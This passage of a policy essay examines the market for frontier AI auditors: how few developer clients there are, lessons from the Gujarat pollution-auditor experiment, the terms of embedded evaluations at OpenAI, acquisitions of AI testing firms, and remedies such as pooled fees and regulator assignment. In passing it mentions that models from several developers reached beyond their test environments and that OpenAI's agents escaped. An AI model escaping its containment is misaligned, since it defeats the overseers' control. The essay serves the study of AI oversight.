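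A reasonable estimate is that these laws will give AI auditors 6 to 10 paying customers in the next few years. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice had a similar number in mind, 5 to 15 companies. Illinois will soon provide a better figure. Large developers must file a disclosure statement there from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have, which auditors can also use to find potential clients.

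To estimate how many vendors so few customers could support, suppose a specialist auditor needs $3 million a year for about a dozen experts and their computing. That figure is invented, but the prices come from estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Developers | Price per audit | Audits a year | Total spending | Specialist auditors supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $300,000 | 1 | $1.8 million | 0 |
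| 6 | $600,000 | 1 | $3.6 million | 1 |
| 10 | $600,000 | 1 | $6 million | 2 |
| 10 | $1 million | 1 | $10 million | 3 |
| 10 | $600,000 | 2 | $12 million | 4 |

The most generous case supports only four. Continuous monitoring would cost several million dollars per developer and could support more, but none of these rules clearly requires it of every developer. The federal draft comes closest, with "ongoing" verification and a power to demand continuous oversight in some cases. The Illinois audits might cost less than these estimates, since they can consist mostly of checking documents.

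With ten developers and two auditors, each auditor would have about five clients. Losing one would cost it a fifth of its income, so each client would have considerable influence over its auditor. A new auditor would have to win several clients from the established two before it could cover its costs.

Big accounting firms have an advantage in a market this small because they already have other income. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research might then work as subcontractors, running the technical tests while the accounting firm signs the report. The evaluators would have paid work but would no longer control the conclusions.

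The small number of clients also makes a common interface more valuable. At the costs in the earlier invented example, an auditor earning $3 million a year from five clients would spend two thirds of one year's income on separate connections, or a fifth on a common interface. An auditor that only reads documents wouldn't need either kind of connection.

### The much larger market for monitoring

Businesses that use AI are a more promising source of income for auditors than AI developers are. If 1,000 businesses each paid $50,000 a year for monitoring, they would spend $50 million, while ten developers buying million-dollar audits would spend $10 million. A vendor that served all 1,000 businesses would lose 0.1% of its income if one left. A market of that size could support several competing vendors, as the market for Windows security software does.

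These businesses buy monitoring to protect their own files, money and customers, so vendors don't need an audit law to sell to them. The new rules may still increase demand. Airia (2026), which sells software for managing AI, tells businesses that the Illinois duties will reach them through contracts and procurement. Airia profits if they believe this, but a developer under audit could plausibly ask its business customers for better records. StateScoop reports that California has also tightened its oversight of AI companies that want state contracts, and these companies must now address risks such as bias and harmful content.

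However, customers in the larger market won't pay for every kind of inspection. A bank that monitors its coding agents has little reason to pay for a study of whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon, and it couldn't give an auditor access to the model's weights. The natural buyers of that study are the model's developers, and there are only about ten such companies.

None of the four rules helps monitoring vendors get better access. The Illinois Act gives rights to the auditor a developer hires, and the federal draft would do the same for licensed auditors. Apollo Research would still depend on the hooks Anthropic and OpenAI choose to provide for Watcher.

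### Customers before standard access

Demand for AI audits is emerging before auditors have a standard way to access systems, though much of that demand is still only promised. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, California requires none, and the accord has no penalties. All the rules that call for audits specify who should hire an auditor more fully than how the auditor would connect to the systems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law on advanced AI, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

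This order of events partly supports the customers-first view. In Illinois, the duty to buy an audit came with a right of access, and the legislature didn't need to design an interface first. The six companies in the accord agreed to hire auditors without a law guaranteeing access. If that was a mistake, they and their auditors can correct it in the next contract more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

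But most of the pressure so far has come from governments, rather than from the business customers, insurers and investors expected under the customers-first view. The Illinois legislature passed its bill in May, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The accord followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had reached beyond test environments, and the White House negotiated the deadlines. Supporters of voluntary standards can also claim the accord as a success, although the companies signed it after one state had made audits compulsory and while Congress had a stricter draft.

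The contracts that the six companies sign by 31 December will be a good test of whether a determined buyer can obtain access for auditors without a mandate. It can if auditors get full reasoning text, enough time and models without safeguards. If they get a few days in an office with a list of agreed questions, as OpenAI's investigators did, paying customers alone aren't enough. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened, because the December commitments don't require the companies to publish the terms.

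## Who pays AI auditors, and whether tool makers stay independent

An auditor with only five clients, any of which could replace it, has a reason to go easy on them. The best experiment on how much this matters and what can be done about it took place in polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, which visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

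The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
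- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the plants.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors closest to the engineers' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
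| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

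Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The old system also had formal safeguards that let the regulator strike off auditors for filing false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The plants themselves became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mostly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the estimate, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.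 Still, it is impressive that paying auditors differently reduced pollution at all. It probably helped that the regulator punished the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to nearly one plant in ten.

The new rules came as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI auditor makes a $100,000 profit on each yearly audit and expects to lose the next three if it criticises the developer. An honest report then costs it $300,000. If a second team re-checks one audit in five and always catches a softened report, the penalty for softening must exceed $1.5 million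 to make honesty more profitable. If a regulator assigns the auditors, an honest report doesn't lose them work, so a small penalty is enough.

AI audits would be harder to re-check than pollution audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two AI evaluators may honestly disagree because they used different tests. To re-check an AI audit, the second team would have to repeat the first team's tests on the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep that version available.

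### How AI evaluators get money and access

Developers, charities and governments fund AI evaluators, and some evaluators get money from more than one of these sources. Governments also run their own evaluators and can hire private ones, but the European Commission's independence rules may make it difficult for an evaluator to work for both the Commission and developers.

Even an evaluator with its own money usually needs the developer's permission for access. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would let outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement known as embedding. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four groups would take part in a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

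Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in more detail. Transluce's staff will have six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce but will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

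These terms came two months after evaluators asked for their own in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it. The forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce got |
|---|---|
| No reward that depends on the findings | No payment at all, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
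| The access that senior staff have for similar work | A handful of models with their full reasoning text, plus selected tests, transcripts and documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Temporary redactions, only to protect critical interests | OpenAI may ask to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | A board committee gets the full report, and Transluce can take unresolved disputes to it |
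| Funding that would survive unflattering findings | No such guarantee among the published terms |

Transluce got much more than the researchers who spent six days investigating OpenAI's escaped agents. It may also use some of its own tools, which the Illinois audit law doesn't guarantee. But the chair of the evaluators' network couldn't get, or didn't insist on, several of the network's minimum conditions, which suggests OpenAI had most of the bargaining power.

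OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that the access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are looser than what Altman promised.

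To its credit, Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets readers recognize a weak audit, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence.

### Pressure that doesn't involve a fee

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for better access next time. The report may well be blunt anyway, but a developer can put pressure on an evaluator by offering future access, even without paying it.

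Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, says evaluators have admitted this worry to her. She quotes them in *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), an article by Khari Johnson of CalMatters in Lost Coast Outpost, as saying they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in." She wonders what they leave out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and names no evaluators, but it is what we would expect from the Gujarat results.

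Apollo Research has more at stake than an evaluator that sells no products. Its Watcher monitor relies partly on OpenAI's hooks, so a dispute with OpenAI over an evaluation could also threaten that product. The evaluators' letter says embedded organisations shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. It doesn't say whether relying on a developer's interface counts as such business.

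Embedding evaluators in a company can also affect their judgement. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks and become reluctant to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo says auditors need access to people more than to documents, and embedding is a good way to get it. Shorter placements and staff rotation might keep some of that access while making close friendships less likely.

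Developers also want some control over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that evaluators there could publish their findings, but that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it gives the company time to prepare its defence.

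### Charities, job offers and competitors' money

Grants let an evaluator turn down a developer's money, but the donors may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces money from billionaires who invest in AI companies, through charities they fund, to evaluators. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. Staff also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust someone with similar connections to inspect oil companies.

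The question is fair, but a map of connections doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The direction of any bias is also unclear, since many of these donors give because they think AI is dangerous. Repeat measurements by engineers allowed Duflo and colleagues to prove that Gujarat's auditors were filing false reports. A similar programme of re-checks for AI evaluations would be more informative than further argument about connections.

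*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a stronger case against AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. The standard's checklist covers whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not recent jobs, past consulting or job offers. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist was still correctly marked "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, but another evaluator could follow the same checklist without disclosing such talks.

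Scientific journals have dealt with this for years. *PNAS*, for example, treats an interest as relevant if it existed in the four years before an author submitted a paper. The Forum could easily add a similar period to its checklist.

The standard also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire will now assess OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The danger in this case is that the report might be too harsh, or that a rival with a stake in the evaluator might learn from it. American heart-disease guidelines offer a possible rule, which lets experts with ties to a competing drug company join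 the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

The White House accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or by choosing a narrow audit that skipped the developer's main risks. Her criticism is correct, even though she runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from the qualifications and quality reviews she recommends.

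A narrow audit can be useless even if the auditor is honest. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. So rules on auditors' independence have to come with rules on what they examine.

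### What happened to the testing companies

Companies that sell AI testing and monitoring tools could lose their independence in a different way, by being acquired. Several have been sold since 2024.

| Company | What its tools do | Buyer | Year of announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Test AI models for weaknesses and filter what goes in and out | Cisco | 2024 |
| Protect AI | Scan AI models and applications for security flaws | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 |
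| Lakera | Block malicious instructions sent to AI applications | Check Point | 2025 |
| Promptfoo | Help programmers test AI applications and find ways to break them | OpenAI | 2026 |

All four grew by selling to businesses that wanted to use AI safely, and none needed an interoperability mandate to get started. They could do much of their work through ordinary interfaces or on their customers' systems. This supports the view that paying customers matter most, at least for security tools.

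Palo Alto Networks and Check Point are mainly security companies, and Cisco sells security products alongside networking equipment. All three earn money by protecting customers, so they have less reason than an AI developer to hide a model's weaknesses. The tools they bought are still independent of the leading AI developers, but they are not independent when used to check their new owners' AI products.

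Promptfoo is a clearer loss. Businesses can use it to compare models from competing developers, and OpenAI, one of those developers, now owns it. OpenAI could make the tool work best with its own models, or be slow to add tests that they fail. It may do neither, but a customer would reasonably want a second tool. Promptfoo's basic code is open-source, so anyone can copy it and maintain a separate version, which limits the damage.

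Other toolmakers have remained independent of the big companies. Apollo Research still sells Watcher, and Transluce still offers Docent, its tool for reading agents' logs. Transluce is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders who could make money by selling it. That protects it from a takeover, but its survival is little evidence that an independent business can support itself through sales. Goodfire has taken investment from an AI developer but has not been bought.

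These examples aren't a complete list, and acquisitions attract more attention than companies that stay independent. But the pattern resembles the one in design software, where larger companies bought Solibri and Navisworks.

### Why a common interface won't prevent a sale

The earlier example of a monitoring vendor can show why. Covering five AI developers costs the vendor $2 million with separate connections or $600,000 with a common interface. If 20 customers pay it $50,000 each, it takes in $1 million. Leaving out salaries and running costs, as before, it loses $1 million with separate connections and makes $400,000 with the common interface.

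By making the vendor profitable, the mandate also made it worth buying. A large security company could sell the same tool to 200 of its existing customers for a total of $10 million, or $9.4 million after the cost of the connections. The tool is worth far more to that company than to the vendor's founders, so both sides would gain from a sale at any price between those two values.

However, the interface makes a vendor that has been sold easier to replace. A new company can connect to all five developers for $600,000 instead of $2 million, so customers who don't trust the new owner may soon have an alternative. The buyer could also build its own tool for the same $600,000, so if it buys the vendor instead, it might be paying mainly for the staff and reputation. An interoperability mandate can therefore help keep independent tools on the market, even though it can't keep any particular toolmaker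 independent.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A developer cutting the pay of an auditor it dislikes | The developer can still choose a lenient auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping around for a favourable report | The regulator may choose badly, and the developer may still restrict access |
| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The developer chooses the next auditor |
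| Limits on ownership | A developer buying its own inspector | Pressure through contracts, jobs and access |

Rotation is the weakest of these on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsely passing 29% of readings. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one. The United States considered compulsory rotation for company accounts in 2002. Three former heads of the financial regulator supported it, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which instead restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients. Rotation has the further problem in AI that few evaluators are qualified. If there were only two, each could expect to get its old client back.

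Pooled fees would be fairly easy to set up for the largest developers. If ten of them each paid $1 million a year into a fund, it could pay for ten serious audits, and no single developer could threaten an auditor's income. But if developers picked their own auditors, auditors could still win work by being lenient. Somebody must also pay into the fund, and the Gujarat experiment used money raised for the study, so it didn't test whether plants would have paid a compulsory levy or fought it.

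Having a regulator assign auditors addresses that weakness and fits well with pooled fees. The regulator could choose at random among the auditors qualified for a particular test, so auditors would gain nothing by pleasing the developer. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge who was qualified, and a way to handle developers' objections. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see its secrets. But a neutral body should decide whether objections on those grounds are genuine, because developers could otherwise use security screening to reject tough auditors.

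The Gujarat experiment tested assigning auditors to plants, paying them from a common pool and re-checking their work together, so the evidence is strongest for combining all three. AI auditors would also need a right to return after a critical report. Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution with their own equipment once they were at the plant, but an honest AI auditor with guaranteed pay could still learn very little if its access to the system were poor.

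Limits on ownership are the only remedy here that directly addresses sales like Promptfoo's. A law could say that a tool no longer counts as independent for required audits once an AI developer owns more than a small share of its maker. The founders could still sell to a developer, but the company would lose its required-audit business. The rule should also cover competitors' stakes, because of cases like Goodfire's. Investors often back young companies in the hope of selling them later, so ruling out some of the richest buyers would make it harder for tool makers to raise money. Leaving security companies free to buy tool makers, as Palo Alto Networks and Check Point did, would reduce that problem without giving developers control.

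Insurers could also help. An insurer that covers losses caused by AI will lose money if it relies on a lenient audit, so it has a good reason to choose a strict auditor. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company, the specialist insurer that supports audits. It combines a review of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But insurers care about the losses they have agreed to cover, which are unlikely to include all the harm from a catastrophe.

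Most of these remedies suit audits that the law requires of a few large developers, rather than monitoring tools such as Watcher. A vendor with hundreds of business customers doesn't need a regulator to assign its work or a fund to pay it, because losing one customer wouldn't ruin it. But an AI developer can still withdraw the hooks the tool depends on or buy the company, so guaranteed access and limits on ownership would protect the vendor better than any change to its fees.
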